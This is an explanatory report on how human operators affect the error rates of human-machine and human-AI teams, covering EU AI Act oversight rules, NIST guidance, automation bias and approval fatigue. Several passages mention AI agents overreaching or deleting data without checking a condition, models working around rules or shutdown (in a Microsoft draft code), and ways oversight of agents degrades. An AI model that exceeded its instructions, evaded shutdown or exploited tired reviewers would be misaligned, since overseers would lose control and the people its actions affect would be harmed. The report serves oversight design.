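# How human operators and interface design change the risk of human-machine teams

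## What a human-machine team is and how an operator changes its error rate

A human-machine team is one or more people and an automated or AI system that share a task and affect each other's actions. Examples include a nurse working with a tool that warns of a patient's decline, and a programmer who hands a job to a coding AI and reviews the result. The National Academies report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) counts an AI system as a team member if it has its own role and works interdependently with the others. The report adds that calling it a teammate does not imply that it resembles a human or that people have given up control. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, defines teaming more narrowly, by shared goals, divided responsibilities and ongoing coordination and negotiation. A warning tool doesn't negotiate, but it still changes what the nurse does, so the broader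 definition is more useful for thinking about risk.

In this report, the operator is the person who uses, directs, monitors or approves the machine's work while it runs. The EU's AI Act defines the word differently. On the European Commission's *Article 3* page, an "operator" is a provider, manufacturer, importer, distributor or deployer of the system, so a hospital that deploys a system is an operator, but a nurse who uses it there is not.

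Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study and design of how people use computer systems. ACM's *HCI* page, part of a 2013 computing curriculum, advises developers to design the interface early because choices about a program's core functions can help or hurt the interface. Human factors, also called ergonomics, is a related field that developed around cockpits, industrial plants and control rooms. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Other Definitions of HF E* page defines it as having two aims, human well-being and the performance of the whole system. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, says the two fields developed largely separately for decades and argues that designers of AI tools now need both.

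### Four operator roles

Operators' options for dealing with a machine's mistake depend on when they encounter it. An operator who decides with advice sees the machine's recommendation before making the decision. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested this arrangement on default judgments, the rulings a court can enter when a defendant does not respond. Reviewers checked whether each case met a set of requirements, and some reviewers saw an AI's recommendations. These assisted reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes and generally did better than both the unassisted reviewers and the AI alone, but they also followed some wrong recommendations on points that unassisted reviewers got right.

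Monitoring is different because the operator may have no output to check. If air traffic control software misses two aircraft on conflicting paths, it gives no alert, and the controller has to notice the conflict without one. Some systems also run too fast or produce too much for anyone to follow. The National Academies use the term "on-the-loop control" for these systems, where the operator is expected only to switch the system off or change its behaviour after an error, not to prevent the error.

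An operator who takes over has to do the machine's job, often at short notice and in the middle of a problem. On China Airlines Flight 006 in 1985, a Boeing 747 lost power in one engine while the autopilot was flying. The autopilot's corrections hid the problem from the crew, and when they disengaged the autopilot, the aircraft rolled and fell some 30,000 feet.

Directing an AI agent is the newest of these jobs. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out many steps, such as editing files or sending messages, with limited human direction. Its operator sets the goal, may approve steps, and judges the result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before an intervention. It also cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They ran generic checks instead of producing evidence that could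 expose a fault, and they felt confident while missing silent defects, which cause no visible failure.

One job can combine several of these roles. A driver using lane-keeping software monitors it for an hour and then has a second or two to take over.

### The team's error rate

Risk is the likelihood of harm combined with its severity, as the AI Act defines it. A simple model of the likelihood has a machine that gives yes-or-no answers and an operator who reviews every one. The machine's error rate is *e*. The operator's catch rate, *c*, is the share of the machine's errors that the operator notices and corrects. The false-override rate, *f*, is the share of the machine's correct answers that the operator changes or rejects.

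A wrong answer can now come out of the team in two ways. Either the machine errs and the operator misses it, which happens in *e*(1 − *c*) of all cases, or the machine is right and the operator overrules it, which happens in (1 − *e*)*f* of them. Adding the two gives:

team error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The model assumes that operators correct every error they catch, and that overriding a correct answer makes it wrong. Both assumptions hold when there are only two possible answers and the operator's answer is final. They are less reliable in other cases. For example, a doctor choosing among a dozen diagnoses can reject a wrong one and pick another wrong one. The model also ignores timing, which matters a great deal when a pilot takes over, and it fits an AI agent only if we treat each approval as a separate yes-or-no decision.

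Here is what two different reviewers do to a machine that is wrong 5% of the time, per 10,000 answers:

| | Machine errors that remain | Correct answers overridden | Total wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 500 | 0 | 500 | 5% |
| Reviewer with *c* = 40%, *f* = 3% | 300 | 285 | 585 | 5.85% |
| Reviewer with *c* = 80%, *f* = 1% | 100 | 95 | 195 | 1.95% |

The weaker reviewer catches 200 machine errors but introduces 285 by wrongly changing 3% of the 9,500 correct answers, so the team makes more errors than the machine alone. Counting only the catches would make the review look successful. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), calls oversight "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. This reviewer fails that standard on accuracy, though the standard also covers fairness and accountability.

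Some formal models leave out reviewer error. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), which covers how to choose cases for human review, assumes that reviewers are always correct, so *c* is 100% and *f* is zero. This simplification is deliberate, to keep reviewer error from obscuring the effects being studied. Under that assumption, review can never introduce errors, and the only remaining decision is how much of it to use.

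### How selective a reviewer has to be

A reviewer lowers the error rate when *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f* is less than *e*. Cancelling *e* from both sides leaves (1 − *e*)*f* < *ec*, which says that the operator must create fewer errors than they remove. Rearranged, the condition is:

*c*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

At a machine error rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 0.95/0.05, or 19, so the reviewer has to be 19 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. At 1% the figure is 99. A better machine therefore needs a more selective reviewer, and someone who reduced the team's errors before an upgrade can increase them afterward. The stronger reviewer in the table, whose ratio is 80, would raise the error rate of a machine that errs 1% of the time to 1.19%. Catching more errors cannot always compensate, because *c* cannot exceed 100%. At *e* = 1%, even a reviewer who catches every error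 adds more errors than they remove once *f* passes about 1.01%. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare targets, so in practice *c* may well fall as the machine improves.

Measured ratios can be far below 19. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI judge that scores teaching videos. Its developers planted 26 wrong scores among the judge's outputs, each at least two points off, and asked 12 experts how much they agreed with what they saw. The experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores, a ratio of 4.4. If each flag had become an override, reviewers like these would have improved on the machine's scores only if it was wrong more than about 18.5% of the time.

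Flagging an error does not correct it, though. The same experts changed their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error and in 17% of cases where it was correct. The paper interprets this as a sign that experts notice bad outputs without acting on them. This is weak evidence, because an expert who spots a bad AI score may be right to keep their own rating. But in a workplace where the AI's answer stands until somebody changes it, an error that someone notices but doesn't correct remains in place, so the true *c* is lower than the share of errors noticed.

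*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) has a much larger sample of over 41,000 human judgments, across ten datasets that range from skin lesions to fake headlines. The AI was right 77% of the time, which puts the break-even ratio at about 3.3. When people's first answer conflicted with the AI's, they kept it 80% of the time when the AI was wrong, but they switched only 34% of the time when the AI was right. The 80% covers only cases where the person had started out right. The AI was wrong in 23% of cases, and in roughly 10% of all cases the person had made the same mistake and had no disagreement to act on. Assuming that nobody abandons an answer the AI shares, these averages imply a *c* of about 45% and an *f* of about 18%. The ratio is then 2.5 and the team's error rate about 26%, against 23% for the AI alone. This is rough arithmetic on pooled figures, and in some of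 the datasets the advised people beat the AI.

Telling operators to be more suspicious does not fix a low ratio. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, explain why using signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity (how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones) from response bias (how readily the person reports an error on given evidence). A more suspicious operator challenges more of everything, so *c* and *f* both rise, and *f* usually rises proportionally faster. Greater sensitivity can raise *c* without raising *f*. Likewise, a test that scored people only on the errors they caught would give full marks to someone who rejected every answer.

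For the same reason, the share of outputs an operator overrides is by itself a poor guide to the team's error rate. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. The team scores 100% if the person overrides only the wrong answers, and 33.3% if they override only correct ones.

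### When one kind of error costs more

A reviewer can increase the number of mistakes a team makes and still reduce the total harm, because some mistakes are more severe than others. Suppose a tool has marked 10,000 skin lesions as harmless, and 500 of them are cancers. A dermatologist with the weaker reviewer's rates checks them all. She sends 200 of the cancers for biopsy, misses the other 300, and orders 285 needless biopsies. The team has made 585 mistakes, compared with 500 for the tool alone, so average accuracy has dropped. But if a needless biopsy does one unit of harm and a missed cancer does ten, total harm has fallen from 5,000 units to 3,285.

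Write *M* for the harm of a machine error that gets through and *O* for the harm of wrongly overriding a correct answer. Review then reduces expected harm when:

*c*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e* × *O*/*M*

When *M* is ten times *O*, the threshold for a machine with a 5% error rate drops from 19 to 1.9, and the dermatologist's ratio of about 13 is well above that. She would reduce harm even if a missed cancer were only one and a half times as bad as a needless biopsy. With other weights, a reviewer who improves accuracy can still increase harm. If each false override does five times the harm of a missed error, as it might where an override halts a production line, the stronger reviewer in the table raises total harm from 500 units to 575.

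The same weights set the threshold for overriding a single answer. If *p* is the operator's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, they should override when *pM* exceeds (1 − *p*)*O*. When the harms are equal, this means overriding only if the answer is more likely wrong than right. With a ten-to-one weighting, the operator should override whenever the chance of error is above one in eleven, even though many of those overrides will be wrong. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) gives the general version, in which the best threshold depends on the separate values of the four possible outcomes (a correct or mistaken yes, a correct or mistaken no).

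Checking for errors also takes operators' time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) analyzes a review task in which an AI acts as the reviewer, counting each check as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours (600 minutes). A full check consists of nine checks and takes 27 minutes, so checking everything saves time overall only when the error rate is above 27/600, or 4.5%. This threshold assumes that a full check finds every error, as it did in this task.

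The number of errors depends on the number of decisions as well as the error rate. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a hypothetical agency that reviews applications. AI-assisted development triples the number of applications while better screening halves the agency's error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

Both *c* and *f* can vary for the same person. Automation bias lowers *c*. It is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion, or to do nothing when it gives no alert, despite other evidence to the contrary. Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Without it, an operator has little to compare the machine's answer with. Calibrated reliance means relying on the machine only where it is dependable, which *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes as matching trust to what the system can do.

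People who work on these teams disagree about which part of the arithmetic to change. Some hold that a person must stay in charge, which the oversight rules on the European Commission's *Article 14* page make a legal requirement. They want an operator who understands the system's limits, watches for faults and has the authority to overrule it. Designers from HCI and human factors try to raise *c* and lower *f* by fitting displays, timing and tasks to the operator's attention and judgement. Some safety engineers focus on the workloads, incentives and procedures that shape what operators do, rather than on the individual. Others want people to make fewer decisions and to review only the cases where human review does more good than harm.

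## The view that a person must stay in charge

Supporters of human oversight can accept that a poor reviewer adds errors and still want a person in charge, because error rates don't measure some of what they care about, such as accountability. Someone who loses a job or a benefit through a mistaken decision can demand reasons from the official who made it, ask for a review, and in bad cases see that official disciplined, which is impossible with software. The EU's AI Act contains one rule of this kind. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, police may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on a system that identifies people from recorded biometric data, such as stored video.

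A company can be held accountable for a system even if nobody reviews its individual decisions. An executive who approved a benefits tool can explain why the agency bought it, but probably can't explain why the tool refused a particular claimant. Someone must have looked at the case to explain that refusal.

People also know things about a situation that nobody gave the machine. Suppose a benefits tool flags a claimant for missing three appointments, and the caseworker remembers a phone call from the hospital. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, notes more generally that representing people's circumstances in mathematical models can remove necessary context. This kind of knowledge can raise the catch rate *c* from the previous section without raising the false-override rate *f*, because it is evidence about this claimant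 and not a reason to distrust the tool in general.

Developers can only test for situations they think of, and NIST warns that laboratory measurements may differ from the risks that emerge in real use. A person who sees something strange can improvise or stop the system. The formula in the previous section leaves out the benefit of stopping because it treats each answer separately. If a change in data format causes a tool that handles 1,000 claims a day to get half of them wrong, a supervisor who shuts it down after one day leaves 500 bad decisions to repair. After 30 days there would be 15,000. Even a supervisor who is mediocre at judging individual claims might notice that refusals have doubled.

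### What the EU's AI Act requires

The Act's oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, a category that depends largely on how a system is used. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants. Article 14 sets requirements for the system's design, and Article 26 places duties on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. According to *Deployer obligations*, from the Austrian regulator RTR, providers build the basic oversight tools and deployers assign competent people to use them.

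Article 14 requires a design that enables the people overseeing the system to do five things. For a recruiter using a tool that ranks applicants, they would look something like this:

- Understand what the tool can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies, such as a sudden run of low scores for applicants from one college.
- Remain aware of automation bias when using the ranking.
- Interpret the output correctly. A score of 80 might mean an 80% chance of doing well in the job, or only a place in the top fifth of applicants.
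- Disregard or reverse a ranking, or decide not to use the tool for a particular vacancy.
- Interrupt the tool with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 concerns what the recruiter is able to do, and doesn't oblige the recruiter to catch anything. It qualifies the whole list with "as appropriate and proportionate". It also presents oversight as a safeguard, particularly against risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists those requirements as risk management, data governance, documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

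The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Under the European Commission's text of Article 14, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Suppose both have the weaker reviewer's rates from the previous section, *c* = 40% and *f* = 3%, and make mistakes independently. The chance that both miss a false match is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, down from 60% with one reviewer. The chance that at least one of them rejects a correct match rises from 3% to about 5.9%. That is a good trade if a false match leads to a wrongful arrest and a rejected match only delays the police. The gain shrinks if the same resemblance fools both reviewers. EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do a great deal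 of damage.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must keep automatic logs under their control for at least six months and, in many cases, tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. The logs and notices support accountability, because someone who doesn't know that a machine was involved is unlikely to challenge its output.

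Neither article applies yet. Deployers had been preparing for 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. For high-risk AI embedded in products, the date is 2 August 2028. The delay was meant to ensure that companies had technical standards and guidelines before the requirements began, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The amendment did not change the wording of the duty to assign competent people, as the amended text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

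### Human roles in the NIST framework

NIST's framework is voluntary and sets outcomes for organisations to aim for under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The outcome closest to the EU rules is Govern 3.2 in *AI RMF Core* (2023), which calls for policies that "define and differentiate roles and responsibilities" for people working with and overseeing AI. Govern 2.3 makes executives responsible for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying a system, so accountability doesn't rest on the operator alone.

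Under the Map function, which establishes the context of a system's use, organisations document the limits of the system's knowledge and how people may use and oversee its output (Map 2.2). They also define and assess how operators become proficient with the system (Map 3.4) and how people oversee it (Map 3.5). Before a warning tool reached the ward, a hospital following these outcomes would have to write down which patients the tool was unreliable for and how nurses would learn that.

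In Appendix C of the framework, NIST describes arrangements that range from fully manual to fully autonomous, and says that some systems, such as those for video compression, may not need human oversight. It also acknowledges that in some tasks that depend on perceptual judgement, AI can amplify human biases, so that the person and the AI together make more biased decisions than either would alone.

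NIST writes in the appendix that further study is needed on how far people are "empowered and incentivized to challenge AI system output", and suggests collecting data on how often and why operators overrule deployed systems. The number of overrides alone is a poor guide to accuracy, so an organisation would also have to find out which overrides were right and which unchallenged outputs were wrong.

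NIST is revising the framework. According to a notice added to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to several subjects, including diversity, equity and inclusion. Govern 3.2 is under a heading about workforce diversity, so it may move or change even though its content has little to do with that subject.

### Recent promises of human control

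Governments have made broader but much less detailed promises about military AI. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent also gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A commander who approves a campaign and then lets software choose the targets would keep the narrower promise but break the broader one.

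China's written account mentions neither. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". His recommendation does not refer to military decisions. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that the agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

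Presidents Biden and Xi made an earlier, narrower but firmer pledge in November 2024, when they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A written White House statement and an official Chinese summary both included this point, according to a Reuters report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

Even a written version of the 2026 agreement would need definitions. According to Breaking Defense, Beijing tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if it has no human oversight at all and nobody can shut it off. By that definition, a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself is not autonomous as long as it has an off switch. Many people would expect "human involvement" to mean a human in the loop, meaning that a person must take part in or approve the machine's decisions. The two governments could each sincerely claim to have kept humans in control while doing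 very different things. They could settle the matter in a bilateral "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House announced in September and which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A binding global rule looks less likely because Trump rejected global AI regulation around the time of the Shenzhen meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

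In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models, which THE Journal covered that month in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. If models did behave this way, the AI Act's stop button would be worth having, because they would not evade it, but this would not help an operator who never notices that anything is wrong.

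### Presence without the means to intervene

The main objection to this view is that a rule can require a person to oversee a machine without giving that person the time, knowledge or authority to change what it does. One complaint in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* is that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is checking it. IAPP's article on evidence gaps describes teams that, when asked about oversight, point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough.

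Lack of time can remove most of the benefit of review. Suppose the stronger reviewer from the previous section (*c* = 80%, *f* = 1%) needs 12 minutes to check a case properly, but the employer sends 400 cases in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. If the reviewer checks 40 properly and approves the other 360 unread, the overall catch rate is 8%. With a machine that errs 5% of the time, the team's error rate is then about 4.7%, compared with 1.95% if every case were checked properly. The employer can still truthfully report that a qualified person approved every decision, and that person may be blamed for an error they had no realistic chance of catching.

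More accurate machines may make this worse. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an "accuracy-trust paradox" in which people trust accurate systems more and so are less likely to detect their failures. The current text of Article 14 does name automation bias, although the essay criticizes it for not acknowledging such problems. But the article only requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias, and someone can be aware of it and still have no way to tell which outputs are wrong.

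Defenders of the law reply that Article 26 already rules out token oversight. It requires reviewers to have competence, training, authority and support, so they argue that an employer who merely names a reviewer has broken the law, and that the remedy is to enforce it. This is a good answer on authority, since a reviewer who needs a manager's permission to reverse a score plainly lacks the authority the article requires. But reviewers may still not use their formal authority if they have to justify every override in writing but not approvals. NIST says this question of incentives needs more study.

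The reply is weaker on knowledge. Training can teach a recruiter how a ranking tool works and where it tends to fail. But much of the case for human oversight rests on what the person knows about the situation, and all five abilities in Article 14 concern the system and its output. None of them guarantees a caseworker access to the claimant or the claimant's file. "Competence" and "support" might cover such access if a regulator interprets them broadly.

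The reply depends almost entirely on the word "support" to cover the time overseers need. Neither article sets a maximum caseload or a minimum time per case, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Neither article requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch or introduce. Article 14 does say that people must be able to oversee the system "effectively", and a regulator could read this as a demand for better outcomes, as the EU's data protection supervisor does. A deployer could then show compliance by planting known errors among ordinary cases and counting how many its overseers corrected and how many correct answers they changed. The high-risk duties don't start until December 2027, so no regulator has yet had to decide whether 72 seconds a case counts as the necessary support.

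## The view that systems should be designed around the operator's attention and judgement

An overseer with plenty of time and full authority can still miss a machine's errors, because watching a machine is a different job from doing the work, and people are bad at watching. Designers in HCI and human factors therefore want systems that stay safe when the operator loses concentration.

### Bainbridge's ironies

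The classic statement of this view is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a psychologist's paper about industrial plants and cockpits. Engineers often automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable. But they can only automate the tasks they know how to specify, so the operator has to do the tasks that were too hard to automate and also watch the machine. Bainbridge argues that this leaves the operator badly prepared for both jobs.

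Manual skill is the first thing operators lose when automation takes over their work. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-judged actions, while a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. The experienced operator's skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching screens may perform like a novice when the automation fails. If the output then swings, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was wrong.

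Knowledge also fades when people don't use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on supervision by operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would lack that experience.

Operators also lose track of the current situation. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to take over from automation in a hurry has no time for this. Because the automation handles the routine work, a takeover usually comes when something has already gone wrong and the operator needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

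Monitoring is also difficult when a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, because nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and it is unclear how far to trust that judgement if the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", but that is too strong for work that can wait. A programmer can spend an afternoon testing code that an agent wrote in a minute, and some answers are much easier to check than to produce.

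Her remedies include alarms, automatic shutdown where stopping is cheap, simulator practice, and a short period of hands-on control in every shift. She also wants automation to fail obviously, instead of compensating for a fault until the fault is beyond control, as the autopilot did on China Airlines Flight 006. She argues that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a speed they can follow, even if that is less efficient.

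### How attention and judgement fail

Experiments dating back to 1950 found that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't reliably help because, as Bainbridge notes, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace constant watching, but somebody still has to notice if the alarm fails.

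Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the machine gave no alert. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In an error of commission, the operator follows a wrong output, as when a pharmacist dispenses the dose the software recommends even though the patient's chart rules it out. Showing more evidence beside the recommendation might help the pharmacist, but it would do little for a crew who saw no reason to check the navigation system.

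Anchoring occurs when a number or answer that a person sees before forming their own draws their judgement towards it. An insurance assessor who would have priced some damage at $5,000 might settle on $7,000 after seeing an AI's estimate of $8,000, correcting the estimate but not by enough. According to the opinion article in Communications of the ACM, users are unlikely to realise how the timing of a recommendation affects their judgement, so asking them whether it influenced them isn't enough to establish whether it did.

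Taking over is slow because the operator has to work out what is happening before deciding what to do. The same article cites studies in which drivers using adaptive cruise control took longer to respond to hazards. Someone repairing an agent's work after 40 unsupervised edits faces a similar delay, though usually with less danger.

Frequent requests for confirmation cause approval fatigue. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s, often halted with a cryptic error message, and operators pressed P to proceed. In a March 2026 opinion article for C4ISRNET, Mikey Dickerson writes that they restarted it dozens or hundreds of times a day, so confirmation had become meaningless by the time a real malfunction occurred. The machine gave six patients overdoses, and three of them died. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both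 Anthropic and Perplexity identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their own products.

### Matching trust to what the machine can do

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the belief that a machine will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the behaviour that follows. People who trust a machine too much rely on it where it fails, which lowers the catch rate *c*, while people who trust it too little reject good outputs, which raises the false-override rate *f*.

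Lee and See describe three ways trust can match or fail to match a machine's abilities. Suppose a tool that warns of patients' decline catches 90% of cases on a surgical ward and 50% on a children's ward. Calibration is how well a nurse's trust matches the tool's ability. Resolution is how much the nurse's trust changes when that ability changes. A nurse who trusts the tool as if it caught 70% of cases everywhere may be right on average, but trusts it too little on the surgical ward and too much on the children's ward. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments, such as relying on the tool's heart-rate alerts but not its breathing alerts, or relying on it less on a night when a sensor is loose.

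To form this kind of trust, operators need to know what the machine has done so far, how it works, and what its designers built it for. Lee and See call these performance, process and purpose. A good display might show the nurse the tool's past catch rate on each ward, the readings behind the current alert, and a note that the tool is designed for adults.

Their advice is to "design for appropriate trust, not greater trust". The two are easy to confuse because superficial features also affect trust. Studies they review found that people trusted websites more when the pages had cool colours and a balanced layout, and that pilots were more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. The effects of bad early experiences can also last, because people stop using a tool they distrust and so never see it improve.

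Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable machine may sometimes be the better choice if people understand it. Suppose a simple tool is wrong 6% of the time, and its operators understand it well enough to catch 60% of its errors and wrongly override only 1% of its correct answers. By the formula from the first section, the team's error rate is about 3.3%. The weaker reviewer in that section worked with a machine that was wrong only 5% of the time, but their team's error rate was 5.85%.

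Even good calibration has limits. An operator can know that a tool is right 90% of the time on a ward without knowing which alerts are wrong. Calibration also takes experience to build, and a developer who replaces the model behind a tool every few months may make that experience obsolete.

### Why overseeing agents may wear operators down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. Users have to get their work done and also oversee the agent, which produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them. They therefore take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passed its tests. Each shortcut gives users less practice at looking for evidence and doubting what they see, so those abilities weaken and the shortcuts become more tempting.

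This argument combines fatigue and loss of skill, which need different solutions. A break lets a tired reviewer recover, but it doesn't help one who has forgotten how to do the underlying work.

The evidence is better for fatigue than for lasting loss of ability. The position paper reports no experiment of its own, and its evidence for lasting loss comes largely from studies of people who use AI to do a task, including students writing essays and doctors performing colonoscopies. Supervising an agent may cause the same loss, but reviewing is also a form of practice, and someone who reviews carefully might keep or even gain skill.

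### Six groups of measures

Mitchell and colleagues collect six groups of measures for developers and employers. Nearly all come from earlier work, much of it in other settings. They mark only two as new proposals, both of which monitor the quality of review.

Deliberate friction makes operators think before they approve. They might record their own answer before seeing the agent's, which prevents anchoring and leaves a record for audits. They might choose whether to see the AI's output at all, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" before a high-stakes approval. Researchers have tested friction in experiments on AI advice, but an operator who supervises an agent all day may start answering these questions without thinking.

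Employers can also limit which decisions need sign-off. They can let an agent take harmless actions freely, have software check whatever doesn't require judgement, and group related changes for review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) supports asking less often. It models a reviewer who tires with each request, and finds that sending every action for approval can be less safe than sending fewer. This result comes from a model, not a study of people. There is some evidence against letting users set the rules in advance. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies that the users wrote themselves blocked less overreach by the agent than approving each action did.

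Monitoring is meant to measure how well people review an agent's work. Reviewers may have stopped paying attention if their review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or if they disagree with the agent less and less. Both patterns could also mean that the agent has improved. An employer can check which explanation is right by planting errors and seeing whether reviewers catch them. Airport security has long used this method, inserting images of threats into baggage scans.

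Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. If a machine is wrong 1% of the time, planting errors in 5% of its outputs would raise the error rate its operators see to about 6%. Telling them right after each decision which errors were planted should limit the damage to their trust.

The two new proposals are also kinds of monitoring. One tracks whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. The other checks whether an agent's style changes as its reviewer tires, for example by becoming more confident or easier to skim. Both are plausible, but the paper doesn't test either.

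Training includes regular work without AI, like the hands-on period Bainbridge suggested for each shift. It also teaches operators what errors to expect from an agent, how to tell whether fluent output is correct, and how to notice when their own attention is flagging.

The workload group consists of breaks, rotation between tasks and shared shifts. Rotation has direct experimental support from a flight simulation that Lee and See review, in which people who took over an automated monitoring task for ten minutes were substantially better at detecting the automation's failures afterwards. Ten minutes of manual work is a modest demand, but it is harder to arrange for someone who supervises several agents on different projects.

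The last group, role design, concerns who reviews the output and what they gain from it. Reviewers need to know the subject and should not benefit from approving the output, and employers should drop targets that penalize careful review. A sales manager whose bonus depends on sending 10,000 emails is a poor choice to approve an agent's mailing list, and no interface can remove that incentive.

### Redesigning one approval screen

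Suppose a manager at a mail-order company tells an agent to delete duplicate customer records but keep the records of anyone with an open order. The agent makes a list by matching names and postcodes, but doesn't check for open orders. Twelve steps later, it asks for permission to delete the records on the list. The table compares a typical approval screen with a redesigned one.

| Part of the screen | Before | After | Failure it addresses |
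|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Absent | The manager's original request, word for word | Forgetting the exact request |
| Operator's estimate | Absent | A box asking how many duplicates the manager expects, before any count appears | Anchoring on the agent's number |
| Action | "Run cleanup script?" | "Delete 4,312 of 61,000 records from the live customer database" | Accepting the agent's vague description |
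| Effect | Absent | "The list came from matching names and postcodes. 37 of these customers have open orders." | Slow recovery after losing track of earlier steps |
| Evidence | Absent | Links to the 37 records and to the step that made the list | Trusting a summary without checking it |
| Reversibility | Absent | "You can restore these records for 30 days" | Misjudging the stakes |
| Choices | Allow, always allow, deny | Delete all, leave out the 37, reject this deletion, reject this method | Approving out of habit |

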